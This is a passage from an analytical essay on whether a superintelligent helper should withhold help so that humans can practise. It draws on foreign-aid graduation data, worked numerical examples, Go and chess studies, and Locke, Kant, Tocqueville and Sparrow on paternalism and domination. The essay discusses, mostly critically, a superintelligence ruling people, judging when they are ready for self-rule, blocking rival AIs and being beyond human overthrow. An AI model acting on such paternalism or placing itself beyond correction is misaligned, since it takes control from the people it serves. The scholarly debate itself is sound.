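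Most exits are less orderly. *A Better Outcome for the Poorest* (Mathiasen, Landers and Martinez, 2026) reports that 47 of the 78 countries with access to IDA were above its income threshold. Honduras had been above it for about two decades, and Kosovo, at more than five times the threshold, had never been below it. The paper calls for firmer graduation rules because better-off countries are using money that the poorest need, and the World Bank gives the same reason for wanting timely exits. That reason depends on scarcity, so it would not apply to a helper with plenty to give everyone.

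Countries also sometimes return to aid after graduating from it. The World Bank's *IDA Graduates* lists 46 countries that had graduated by July 2020. Twelve of them, about a quarter, later returned, and three of those then left again. Sri Lanka graduated in 2017 and was back by December 2022, after a crisis in which it lost its creditworthiness. Even Korea had to turn to the World Bank again after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, and the rescue took longer to arrive because Korea had already graduated from the Bank's ordinary loans. It is fortunate for these countries that the helper came back, but a helper who can be relied on to return also makes it less urgent to learn to do without one.

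### What practice costs and what it earns

Invented numbers can illustrate the bargain. A helper can provide a woman with something worth 10 a year. She could provide herself with only 2 a year without practice and 6 with it. Learning takes ten years, during which the helper stands back and she averages 4 a year. Another forty years follow.

During the ten years of practice she gets 4 a year when she could have had 10, so she gives up 60 by learning. If the helper then leaves for the remaining forty years, she makes 6 a year instead of the 2 she would have made without practice. That is a gain of 160, which leaves her 100 ahead. If the helper stays, she goes back to receiving 10 a year and doesn't use her skill, so she ends up 60 behind.

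Three things could still justify the restraint when nobody knows that the helper will leave.

1. **The helper might leave.** If the chance is *p*, practice has an expected gain of 160*p*, which exceeds the cost of 60 once *p* is above 37.5 per cent. Put another way, she must expect to spend at least 15 of the forty years alone.
2. **Acting for herself might be worth something.** If it is worth at least 6 a year during the ten years of practice, it covers the cost even if she never uses the skill again. If she values it enough to carry on alone afterwards, she gives up another 4 a year for forty years. The total cost is then 220 spread over fifty years, so a worth of 4.4 a year is enough.
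3. **She might overtake the helper.** If practice eventually brings her to 12 a year, she does better than the helper by 2 a year. Over forty years that gains her 80, which more than covers the cost even if the helper never leaves.

The reasons can also combine. A 20 per cent chance of departure contributes 32 of the 60, and acting for herself contributes the other 28 if it is worth 2.8 a year.

Leaving aside any worth in acting for herself, there are four possible outcomes, each shown here after subtracting the cost of practice:

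| | Helper leaves for forty years | Helper stays |
|---|---|---|
| With practice she reaches 6 a year | +100 | −60 |
| With practice she reaches 12 a year | +340 | +20 |

A helper may hold back so that the recipient can practice and become more capable later. This investment case for restraint disappears only when the helper is both permanently superior, meaning that the recipient never catches up, and permanently available. People easily confuse these two conditions because they usually imagine a vastly more capable superintelligence as always there too.

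The conclusion about the two conditions is more robust than the particular numbers. The figure of 37.5 per cent, for instance, assumes that she can't learn after the helper has gone. If she could learn just as well then, she would average 4 a year for ten years and 6 a year for the next thirty, a total of 220. Practising early would have given her 240, so the gain shrinks from 160 to 20, and early practice isn't worthwhile even if the helper is certain to leave. Practising now would then need another justification, perhaps that the helper is also the only good teacher or that being unskilled and alone is dangerous. If an unpractised person would suffer harm worth −10 a year, about a 9 per cent chance that the helper leaves would be enough to justify early practice.

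A more capable helper makes restraint harder to justify. If help were worth 20 a year, the recipient would lose 160 over ten years without it, which is the most the skill could later regain. Above 20, practising would leave her worse off even if the helper were certain to leave. If a superintelligence is hundreds of times more useful than a parent or donor, a year without its help would therefore be a very large loss. These figures assume that she practises with no help at all. A good tutor gives some help during practice, and if this scaffolding kept her at 7 a year while she learned, it would halve the original loss of 60 and lower the chance of departure needed to justify practice to about 19 per cent.

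### A child who will never match a parent

Suppose a mother is a brilliant accountant and her son is hopeless with money. She can do his tax return in twenty minutes, while he takes a weekend and makes mistakes. Practice will never make him her equal, but most people would still want her to teach him, because she will probably die decades before he does. He has to be able to pay his bills, and he can do that without being nearly as good as she is.

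The son's lessons in this case are worth having even though he never catches up with his parent. This answers the objection that the argument from parenting fails because children catch up with their parents, while humans may never catch up with a superintelligence. Whether the AI will always be around matters much more here than whether humans could ever match it.

His mother could also leave him the name of a good accountant. Then he needs far less skill, perhaps only enough to tell an honest accountant from a crook. But he does need that much, because somebody who knows nothing about money can't easily judge the people who look after it for him, and would find out that he had chosen badly only when the money was gone.

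Now suppose that she is a concert violinist and he is a keen but mediocre player. He will never match her, and her recordings will outlast them both, so he will always have better music than his own to listen to. Still, it would be odd to tell him to give up the violin, even though he isn't preparing for her absence. If she refuses to play a difficult passage for him because he wants to work it out himself, her reason is the second one in the list, and it would still hold if she lived for ever.

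### When help stops without warning

Members of the Development Assistance Committee gave $174.3 billion in aid in 2025, 23.1 per cent less in real terms than the year before, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). IISD's *ODA in Historic Decline* calls this the largest annual contraction on record. American aid fell by 56.9 per cent, which accounted for three-quarters of the drop. Aid for development programmes and projects, which excludes emergency relief, debt relief and the cost of housing refugees in donor countries, fell by 26.3 per cent, also the largest fall on record.

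The United States was still far richer than the countries it had been helping when it stopped being available to help them, which makes it a large real case of the top-left cell in the table. Aid for development programmes had grown by 24.2 per cent between 2019 and 2023 (OECD, 2026), so a government that planned by looking back a few years would have expected it to continue.

The funds that pay for health services soon had less to spend. Mathiasen and colleagues report that the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria raised $12.6 billion in its latest round, down from $15.7 billion in the previous one and short of its $18 billion target. Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, received no American pledge in 2025 and fell about $2.5 billion short. The poorest countries had also come to depend more on the help that remained. For countries that can borrow only from IDA,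 its share of external financing roughly doubled, from 15 per cent in 2017 to just over 30 per cent in 2024. More than 30 IDA countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, so they could not easily borrow to fill a gap. How many people fall ill or die as a result will depend on how much of the lost money governments and other donors replace.

Whether donors should have held back years ago to prepare recipients depends on what the recipients lacked. Imagine a health ministry that lets a foreign agency run its medicine warehouses. If the agency had stepped back in 2015, the ministry might by now be running them competently, and the cuts would hurt less. But suppose another ministry runs its warehouses well and can't afford the medicines. Withholding medicines in 2015 would have taught it nothing, and its patients would have suffered the same loss ten years sooner. At most, it might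 have pushed the government to raise taxes earlier, as Korea did in 1965.

Advance notice could have achieved much of what restraint does, with less loss. In the worked example, if the helper promises to announce any departure ten years ahead, the recipient can take full help until the announcement and then start practising. Any year of practice before that leaves her 6 worse off and gains her nothing. Korea had something like this notice, since its aid shrank over seven years while other finance was available. By contrast, American aid more than halved in one year.

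Practising how to manage without a helper makes most sense when the helper could disappear suddenly. A superintelligence might do so because of a fault, an attack or a decision by whoever controls it, and being cleverer than humans would not rule these out. The right amount of practice depends on how likely an interruption is, how long it would last and how badly people would fare without the help. For a short or unlikely interruption, a little practice could be enough, and people could do it without giving up the help. Passengers on a liner, for example, learn where the lifeboats are and how to put on a life jacket while the ship keeps running.

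## What it would take for humans to catch up

People who say that humans may never catch up with a superintelligence could have either of two standards in mind. One is parity, which means having abilities equal to the helper's. The other is threshold competence, which means having enough ability to run one's own affairs, whatever abilities others have. A woman who cooks decent dinners for her family has threshold competence in the kitchen even if her sister is a famous chef, and she doesn't lose it when her sister gets better.

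Humans might need only threshold competence, like the accountant's son and countries that graduate from aid. A superintelligence could then help them reach it and hand over, and its remaining lead would matter no more than the sister's cooking. This is a strong objection to the view that a permanent gap spoils the comparison with parents and donors.

The objection is right about handover, but it creates a problem for people who want restraint. Humans ran their own affairs, often badly, for thousands of years before AI existed. If they did so well enough, they are already past the threshold, and a helper that holds back to get them there is like a parent still preparing a middle-aged child for adulthood. If they didn't, someone has to say what would be enough and why struggling with unsolved problems would get people there. Restraint as training suits recipients who are below the threshold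 and can reach it by practice, as is clearly the case with small children. It is far from clear that humanity is in that position.

People could also be competent now and lose their competence through disuse. The helper's restraint would then be more like exercise for an adult than schooling for a child, and it would have no natural end.

### Who sets the threshold

The philosopher Daniel Wikler doubts that the threshold will stay where it is. His essay *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* is about people rather than AI, and asks what would happen to everyone else if many people became far more intelligent. *Human Enhancement Ethics*, Julian Savulescu and Nick Bostrom's introduction to the collection that contains the essay, summarises the argument, and so does Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Human Enhancement*. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

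1. Societies restrict some adults with cognitive impairments for their own good. They may bar them from voting or from certain financial decisions, and sometimes limit their movements.
2. The justification is either relative (these adults are much less able than the people around them) or based on a threshold (they lack the ability that life in their society requires).
3. Suppose that enhancement makes many people as superior to today's normal adults as normal adults are to those whom the law now treats as incompetent.
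4. If the justification is relative, today's normal adults become incompetent as soon as these people exist.
5. If it is based on a threshold, normal adults become incompetent once the enhanced build a society that is too complicated for them to navigate.
6. On either view, then, normal adults have no secure right to run their own lives.

Wikler's conclusion is tentative. He thinks that in some circumstances the enhanced might have a duty to treat the rest paternalistically.

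The relative view is hard to believe. If a retired bus driver who votes and manages his pension without trouble moves to a town full of Nobel laureates, he is as capable as he was the week before, and it would be absurd for the town to take away his bank card. The threshold view is harder to dismiss, because under it he loses his rights only if he can't cope.

Michael Gentzel, another philosopher, answers Wikler from within classical liberalism, which he thinks gives the enhanced no permission to restrict people of normal intelligence. His answer needs four premises:

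1. Classical liberalism permits competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good.
2. It permits this because incompetent people can't run their own lives, and not because somebody else could run them better.
3. People of normal intelligence can run their own lives.
4. The arrival of more intelligent people does not change that.

The second premise rules out the relative view. But Wikler's threshold version is an objection to the fourth premise, since the enhanced could change what people must be able to do to run their own lives. Gentzel's side could reply that the enhanced aren't entitled to create the difficulty and then use it as grounds for taking over. Similarly, a council that replaced every staircase in town with a climbing wall could hardly justify moving residents into care homes for their own safety because they can't climb.

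*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* points out that adults already set up political institutions too complex for children and some cognitively disabled adults to take part in effectively, and that most people think adults have a right to do so. "Superenhanced" beings might claim the same right against ordinary humans. The precedent is uncomfortable, though children are a weaker example because they will one day be able to take part.

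*Epistocratic Paternalism* describes an intermediate position in which knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge, but taking charge is plausibly justified when one person's competence is low enough and the other would do enough better. A superintelligence would meet the second condition more fully than any human guardian, so whether it could justifiably take charge would depend almost entirely on how low human competence has to be. If a very large gain can make up for a small deficiency in competence, permanent superiority matters even for people who are competent by ordinary standards.

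The standard reply that adults have capacities that children lack doesn't help much. *Children's Capacities and Paternalism* (Godwin, 2020) argues that this reply is harder to defend than most people assume. If children need protection from the consequences of poor choices, it is unclear why an adult whose choice has the same consequences needs it less.

### Do superior minds make life harder?

Wikler's fifth premise is partly a prediction, and the evidence for it is mixed. He thinks intelligence gives people a bigger advantage in a modern city than on a farm. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want*, a paper on neurotechnology, likewise holds that advanced societies seem to need more and more cognitive capacity to manage complex processes. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* quotes an argument that a technologically sophisticated society may raise the IQ people need for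 a decent life, and that finishing tertiary education takes an IQ of 120. But 120 can't be a requirement, because only about 9 per cent of people score above it, while in many rich countries around half of young adults complete tertiary education.

Technology also makes some things easier. Most drivers can't repair an engine and rarely need to. An eighteenth-century farmhand would find a modern city bewildering, but he might eat better there than an office worker would on an eighteenth-century farm. People can manage in surroundings they don't fully understand, especially with support. Many adults with intellectual disabilities hold jobs, marry and vote in modern cities because others help them with what they find hard.

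The premise depends on what the superior minds choose to build, and a benevolent superintelligence could choose to make life simpler. Yudkowsky imagines a good future with background rules few enough for people to learn in a reasonable time. He thinks such a world would be easier to understand than any modern legal system. He offers this as a guess about what people would want, and would not build it into the AI at the start. Humans could then reach the threshold without becoming smarter, because the helper would have lowered it.

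Wikler's answer, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that if ordinary people insisted on their right to self-determination, they might place unfair burdens on the more intelligent. This argument has some force when both groups are people who must share towns and parliaments. It is much weaker when the superior party is an AI whose purpose is to help, because the AI could do the complicated work out of sight, as a bank settles payments behind a simple cash machine.

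But humans might run their households, schools and elections very well and still be unable to judge whether a superintelligence was running the rest of the world as it said it was, just as people who can use a cash machine can't necessarily tell whether the bank is sound. A simpler daily life would not help them judge this. The accountant's son who needed to know enough to spot a crook had the same problem, but he could ask a second accountant who was roughly as good as the first.

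### Learning from a better player

Computers have been better than people at chess and Go for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. Humans have not regained the lead in either game, but they have learned from the programs.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It assesses each move by using a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. After superhuman programs arrived, the professionals made significantly better decisions. They also tried moves that nobody had played before more often, and these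 new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

A comparison over seven decades can't rule out every other cause. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) looks more narrowly at 749,190 moves by professionals before and after the public release of a Go program. Players made fewer and smaller mistakes after the release, and the improvement was largest early in the game and among younger players. Openings are the easiest part to memorise, so some of the improvement may be recall rather than understanding.

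Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested understanding more directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, for patterns corresponding to strategic ideas. They kept only ideas that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions. The sample was tiny, and the grandmasters' improvement on puzzles does not mean they could play like AlphaZero, but the result suggests that a superior mind can have ideas that humans have missed but can learn.

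These results don't favour restraint by the helper, since professionals improved while free to look up a program's best move in any position when studying. But the players' own tournament rules forbid consulting a program during a game. Players therefore still have to practise without help, and they have a strong reason to do so. A person who never has to play unaided might learn much less from the same program.

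For some people, being competent isn't enough if they still can't match the helper. The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Many other professionals kept playing. They compete mainly against one another, so a program's superiority doesn't stop them from winning titles.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program did not play Go well in general, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. A helper can therefore be far better than humans overall and much worse in a few situations, which gives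 humans a reason to keep their own skills even if they never reach parity.

### A breathing space to grow up

No Go player has matched the best programs through study, so matching a superintelligence would probably require people to alter their minds more directly, through drugs, genes, implants or some means not yet invented. A reader, Samantha Atkins, raised this possibility with Yudkowsky, whose 2004 paper prints the exchange. She thought that even a benevolent AI would be an alien gift that fixed what humanity could not. She asked why humanity should not improve itself instead, using each gain in ability to bring about the next.

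Yudkowsky answered that the best plan he could imagine was for people to live temporarily under an AI guided by their extrapolated volition, "to give humanity a breathing space to grow up". He added that this would still count as humanity solving its own problems, if only at a very abstract level, because the programmers and their donors were human and intended the problems to go away. This second point is weaker than the first, because if one rich villager pays an outside firm to dig a well, her neighbours get water without learning to dig.

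In the main answer, Yudkowsky expects people to eventually take over by voting directly. They will be ready when they know enough and are wise enough that their decisions no longer conflict badly with what they would want on fuller reflection, even if they are still less clever than the AI. How soon they get there depends on how much reflection the standard assumes. If it means what people would want after another year's thought, they might meet it fairly soon, but if it extends as far as the AI can extrapolate, the standard could rise as fast as they improve.

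In the meantime, he also wants the AI to give civilisation emergency first aid without doing humanity's work, and not to argue with people or show them its reasoning. He thinks people should invent their own philosophies, because otherwise they might one day ask their extrapolated volition a question and learn that the only way they know to answer it is to ask it. The AI would hold back so that people practise working out how to live, but it could still stop them dying.

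Enhancement could help with this kind of growing up. In *Autonomy and Enhancement*, Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) argue that most theories of autonomy give an important role to reasoning (logical competence, a grasp of the facts and the ability to examine options critically), so better reasoning should make people more autonomous. They mainly treat this as a matter of degree, but they also consider the view that reasoning matters only up to a threshold, in which case enhancement would help only people who start below it. They doubt that nearly everyone is safely above it, because deception and bias reduce the control that ordinary adults have over their lives.

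If humans caught up through enhancements designed by a superintelligence, they would need far more help than any parent or donor has ever given. A child grows up whether or not anyone ties her laces, and practice shapes how she develops. Adults have no comparable growth ahead of them, so a helper that wanted them to catch up would have reason to intervene and little reason to wait.

Whether and when people catch up depends on whether they must match the AI or only become able to run their own affairs. Suppose that a single number could measure ability. People start at 1, running their own affairs takes 3, and a superintelligence has 100. If people improve by 10 per cent a year, they pass 3 after 12 years. They pass 100 after 49 years if the AI stands still, and catch up with it after about 99 if it improves by 5 per cent a year. If it also improves by 10 per cent, it stays a hundred times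 ahead for ever, but people still pass 3 after 12 years. They would miss that target only if the demands of ordinary life rose as fast as their ability, which is Wikler's fifth premise.

*Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) explains why people might struggle to keep pace. Sparrow supposes that enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so that the best available looks clunky within five years. People could replace an exoskeleton or switch to a better drug. But parents get only one chance to select or edit an embryo, some brain implants may work only if surgeons fit them in early childhood, and scar tissue from one operation can rule out the next. People might spend only two or three years, in their early twenties, at the peak of their powers relative to others, instead of 20 or 30. A state that wanted to prevent this would have to re-equip its whole population every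 few years.

Sparrow grants that slow progress would make obsolescence tolerable, and he sets aside runaway technological acceleration. He is writing about competition among people, but an AI would presumably be easier to update than a person with a ten-year-old implant, so parity with an AI looks even harder. Threshold competence is much less vulnerable to obsolescence. A woman whose outdated implant lets her follow her doctor's reasoning can still follow it after her younger colleagues get better implants, at least until medicine becomes too complicated for her.

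Humanity would not all catch up together, because some people would refuse enhancement. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) describes how resistance to knowledge, social distrust and cognitive biases could produce an enhanced elite and a large unenhanced underclass, even in a decent liberal democracy. Those who refused would then have two superior parties to deal with, the AI and their enhanced neighbours. They would also be in the position Wikler describes, as a result of a choice they were competent to make at the time.

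Refusing to become more intelligent would matter much less if the aim were only for people to be able to run their own lives, since someone who can already do that has met the standard. Yudkowsky briefly considers a stricter possibility, in which a future humanity requires immature minds to grow up, so that a six-year-old must become an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go from there. If a superintelligence counted only minds equal to its own as mature, every adult now alive would be in the six-year-old's position.

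In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) questions whether a very large gain in ability would much benefit the person who receives it. He considers human beings whose mental capacities are no higher than those of the most psychologically developed animals, and asks how strong an interest they have in acquiring normal ones. In his view, the strength of a person's present interest in a future good depends partly on how closely their mind now is connected to their mind when the good arrives. An enormous gain breaks most of those connections, so the person has only a weak interest beforehand in what they would enjoy afterward, even though they may remain the same individual.

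If ordinary humans stand in a similar relation to a superintelligence, the same could be true of them. Going slowly would not clearly solve the problem, because McMahan finds the same discontinuity when low capacities develop into high ones through natural maturation, which takes years. An important difference is that an adult has memories, plans and attachments she could carry over, while the beings he discusses begin with far less. McMahan also calls some implications of his view highly counterintuitive, and concludes that there is still a strong reason to provide normal capacities, because a better life will then be lived. But that reason does not settle whether a particular person would herself catch up.

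Others are less worried that enhancement would change who a person is. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia, who thinks it far from obvious that changing a person's core traits is wrong if she autonomously consents. It also reports the view that people create themselves according to their values, so enhancement could make them more authentic. Both replies are more convincing for modest changes than for changes large enough to match an AI, since a person can hardly foresee what she would value with a mind a hundred times as powerful. A modest change, such as becoming able to check an AI's account of a new treatment, would leave most people recognisably themselves.

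### Permanence is a forecast

Nobody has observed a superintelligence that stayed ahead of humans for ever. Board games show that a lead can last for decades against people who train hard but don't alter their brains, which is little evidence about people who do alter them. Some tasks also have a ceiling. A bright eight-year-old can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no superintelligence will play it better. Humans could match an AI at running a good society if that task has a ceiling they can reach, even if the AI keeps improving at everything else. They may not be able to if the task resembles chess, where the best humans remain well short of the best programs.

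Experts disagree about when AI will overtake people. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. Both forecasts leave open whether humans could later close the gap.

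## Authority with no end date

Parents decide when a young daughter sleeps and which difficulties she faces alone. When she grows up, those decisions become hers, and her parents lose their authority over her as well as the job of raising her. She begins to benefit from her practice at handling difficulties, and there is a limit on how long anyone else may run her life. If humans never match a superintelligence and it never leaves, it is unclear what would end its authority over them.

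### Locke and the twenty-first birthday

Sir Robert Filmer, a seventeenth-century defender of absolute monarchy, traced the power of kings to Adam's authority as a father. The philosopher John Locke replied in his *Second Treatise of Government* that even real fathers have no such power. Parents may govern children only because they have a duty to care for them until they can reason: "he that understands for him, must will for him too." Locke compares a child's subjection to swaddling clothes, which age and reason loosen until they drop off. The power also depends on providing care, so a father who abandons his children loses it and a man who raises a foundling gains it.

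For Locke, a son becomes free when he can understand the law he lives under and keep within it, which English law presumed he could do at twenty-one. He needn't be as wise as his father, but only has to meet the same standard that made his father free. Locke accepts that some people have more ability or virtue than others, but denies that this gives them any right to rule. Generosity doesn't give a benefactor that right either, though a man may owe him more than he can ever repay. On this view, people would owe great gratitude to a superintelligence that had cured every disease, but they would have no duty to obey it.

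Locke does allow permanent guardianship in one case, for people who never acquire enough reason to know the law. But he also holds that nobody can be under a law that hasn't been made known to him, so rules that no human could grasp would not bind humans as laws. This is a reply to the argument that AI should rule permanently because no human could ever understand the laws a superintelligence would devise. A superintelligence that wrote such rules and then declared people incompetent would have created the incompetence itself.

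Another merit of English law was that fathers didn't choose when their authority ended. Locke quotes the theologian Richard Hooker, who thought it much easier to see that someone has come to reason than to define the moment by learned argument. The law avoided this difficulty by setting the age at twenty-one. That must have been too early for some sons and too late for others, but a father who enjoyed being in charge couldn't delay it.

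### Kind rulers

Locke was arguing against rulers who claimed a father's rights, but Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), objected even to rulers with a father's good intentions. If a government treated its subjects as children who can't tell what is good for them, they would have to wait for the ruler to decide how they should be happy, and hope he was kind enough to want them to be. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism" because such subjects have no rights. He didn't assume that the ruler was incompetent. He thought that people could differ greatly in mental ability and still be equal before the law, and that nobody could take on the status of a domestic animal, even by signing a contract.

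His objection applies to withholding help as well as to giving it. A superintelligence that withholds a cure so that people will become more resourceful is arranging their lives to fit its own idea of how they should flourish. It could answer that it compels nobody, since people remain free to look for the cure themselves. That answer is fair if the superintelligence only declines to help, but poor if it also stops a second AI from handing out the cure. It might well have to do that, because a single willing supplier would remove the need for people to become more resourceful.

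Kant condemns the paternal ruler's aim but gives nobody the power to remove him. In Kant's view, the head of state should pass only laws that a whole people could agree to, but nobody may coerce him if he doesn't, and subjects must obey even laws they expect to make them unhappy.

In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville worried about what a kind government would do to its people over time. He imagined an "immense and tutelary power" that would provide for people's security, manage their main concerns and direct their work. He wrote that it would be like a parent's authority if it aimed to prepare people for adulthood, but it would try to keep them in "perpetual childhood". It would promote their happiness only as long as it was the sole source of that happiness.

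Tocqueville thought that official control does the most damage in small matters. Someone who must obey on a few grave occasions still decides everything else, but someone whom officials overrule every day about trifles eventually stops trying. People console themselves with having chosen their own guardians, but he thought elections wouldn't solve the problem because people who had given up running their own affairs would choose badly.

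Tocqueville's worry supports restraint, and it suggests leaving people small decisions, such as school timetables, before large ones, such as asteroid defence. But he was making a prediction, and the cash trials give some reason to doubt that help generally weakens people's will, since recipients in poor countries worked no less on average. Cash leaves decisions to the recipient, though, and he feared a power that makes them. His contrast between preparing people for adulthood and keeping them in childhood also leaves out timing, since a superintelligence could sincerely mean to prepare people and never judge them ready.

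### Who decides when people are ready?

Colonial governments often described their rule as preparation for self-rule. After the First World War, the Covenant of the League of Nations put former German and Ottoman territories under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations", on the ground that their peoples could not yet stand by themselves in the modern world. Colonial rulers claimed to be superior, and they also largely decided when their subjects were ready to govern themselves.

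Colonial rule had no fixed end date comparable to a child's coming of age. Rulers could keep postponing independence by asking for more schools, then for more experienced officials, then for calmer politics. A government that kept the senior posts for its own nationals could even cite the resulting lack of experienced local officials as a reason to delay. Since it profited from the colony, it had a reason to keep finding faults. Helpers with much weaker self-interest may do the same. Ellerman cites Ivan Illich, who argued that the helping professions, such as medicine, teaching and social work, keep discovering new needs for themselves to meet.

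The United Nations General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960) states that all peoples have a right to self-determination, and that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It passed by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, and had 43 African and Asian sponsors (*United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1514*). The declaration also calls for a "speedy and unconditional end" to colonialism, so independence can't depend on passing a test of readiness, even though the word "pretext" alone might cover only dishonest excuses and leave room for sincere doubts.

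The Assembly went further than Locke, whose son is free because he can reason. One argument for going further is that the examiner was not impartial. Another is that people may become fit for self-government only by practising it. In *A response to the question What is Enlightenment*, Kant considers it almost inevitable that a public will enlighten itself if it is left in freedom. If he is right, a ruler who waits for people to be ready first may wait for ever. (Kant had blind spots of his own about readiness. He denied the vote to women, and to servants and labourers because they were not their own masters.)

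The colonial claim to superiority was false and self-serving. Colonial powers had more ships, guns and money than the people they ruled, but not better minds. A superintelligence's superiority could be real, and it might want nothing from humans. If it correctly foresaw that handing a city's water supply over to humans next year would kill thousands of people, it would have a much better reason for delay than colonial governors usually had.

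Even real superiority would not settle who should decide. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls inferring authority from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy." A dentist knows more about a patient's teeth than the patient does, but still needs permission to pull one out. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) similarly separates the ability to detect more errors from the right to choose which ones to correct. It adds that training data and design affect what an AI notices, so an AI may see more than people only in the areas its makers prepared it for.

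A superintelligence that decided when people were ready for its authority to end would also be judging a process it was part of. People could confirm that it was cleverer than they were by giving it problems whose answers they could check, but they would have little way to check its opinion that they needed another fifty years. Yudkowsky's "breathing space" has this weakness because the AI would judge whether people were ready by its own estimate of what they would want if they reflected more fully. A fixed end date would solve this problem, but it might come too soon.

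### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that humans would be unfree under a superintelligence even if it really were superior, meant well and judged people fairly. He begins with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets, and answers that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind.

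He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which a person is free only if nobody dominates her. Pettit says one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people it affects, as those people see them. A government that taxes its citizens need not dominate them if they can challenge and repeal the tax. But a master who lets his slave do as he likes still dominates him, because the master could interfere whenever he chose.

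Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's reasoning in numbered steps. Slightly rearranged, they are:

1. Freedom is something we ought to want.
2. Wanting freedom means wanting nothing to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

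Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence that asked people what they wanted and then did it could interfere arbitrarily. On his account, power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", which means that rulers must listen and that people must be able to stop them if persuasion fails. The ultimate check on governments is that citizens can overthrow them. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any such attempt, so it would spare humans only because it wanted to.

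Sparrow calls this assumption "an article of faith" in that literature. It holds only if a superintelligence has the means to dominate people as well as the intelligence, for example because it runs the power stations and hospitals. No human can beat the best chess programs, but those programs dominate nobody because they control only their pieces.

It also matters what we mean by saying an AI "could" act against humans. Sparrow grants that humans would stay free if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to act against them. He doubts that anyone could build in such limits, and that something with them would be a genuine agent. Luck thinks the doubt about agency could go too far, because decent people are agents even though they can't form a desire to torture a child for fun. Sparrow's doubt about whether anyone could build the limits is more serious. He also points out that if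 engineers fixed the AI's motives permanently, its idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own, and nobody could correct it.

### Luck's reply

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the superintelligence with God, meaning any agent with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI. Humans could not overthrow God or control what God did. They also could not look God in the eye as an equal, which is Pettit's informal test for whether people live free of domination. If Sparrow's argument is sound, we should also want God not to exist, so anyone who would be glad of God must reject one of its premises.

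This will not trouble people who are content to do without God. The comparison also concerns what we should want to exist, while Sparrow mainly asks whether we should build something. A perfectly good God is good by definition, but an AI's friendliness would depend on engineers who might have made a mistake. Someone could consistently welcome a perfect ruler but refuse to build one that only seemed perfect. Luck is not especially confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

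Luck would revise the premise that we should want to be free. Luck thinks we should want to be "optimally free", which means having as much freedom as we can while something is still able to stop us for the right reasons. In Luck's example, a future humanity has grown decadent and fearful, and sets out to attack every alien civilisation that might rival it. If the superintelligence can never act against human interests, humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life, but if it can, it stops them. Luck says the future in which it stops them is better, and it is hard to disagree.

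But the superintelligence in this example is protecting aliens from humans. A police officer who stops an assault isn't being paternalistic, so the example doesn't support a helper that overrules people, or holds things back from them, for their own improvement. Luck's comparison with parents, which draws on Anca Gheaus, is more relevant. Gheaus argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, though as little as possible, because removing that power would sacrifice the care and intimacy that children need. But children outgrow their parents' power, and Luck acknowledges that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not.

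One could also deny that wanting to be free means wanting not to be dominated. *Digital Domination* (2025) defends the republican view but refers to critics, such as Carter, who understand freedom as non-interference. If they are right, a superintelligence that could interfere but never did would leave people as free as before. That seems wrong in the case of the slave with the indulgent master, who still has to watch his master's moods. Sparrow says that many women and employees will recognise this position, and he expects humans to pander to a superintelligence as dogs and cats do to their owners.

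Much of what makes the slave's position so bad, though, is the real chance that his master will turn on him. The smaller that chance became, the less people would need to flatter or fear the superintelligence. They would still lack control over it, which is a loss, but some might accept that in exchange for an end to malaria. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which humans should agree to become an AI's pets. If so, he has identified a serious drawback of a friendly superintelligence, which the benefits would have to outweigh.

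### Restraint that the helper can end

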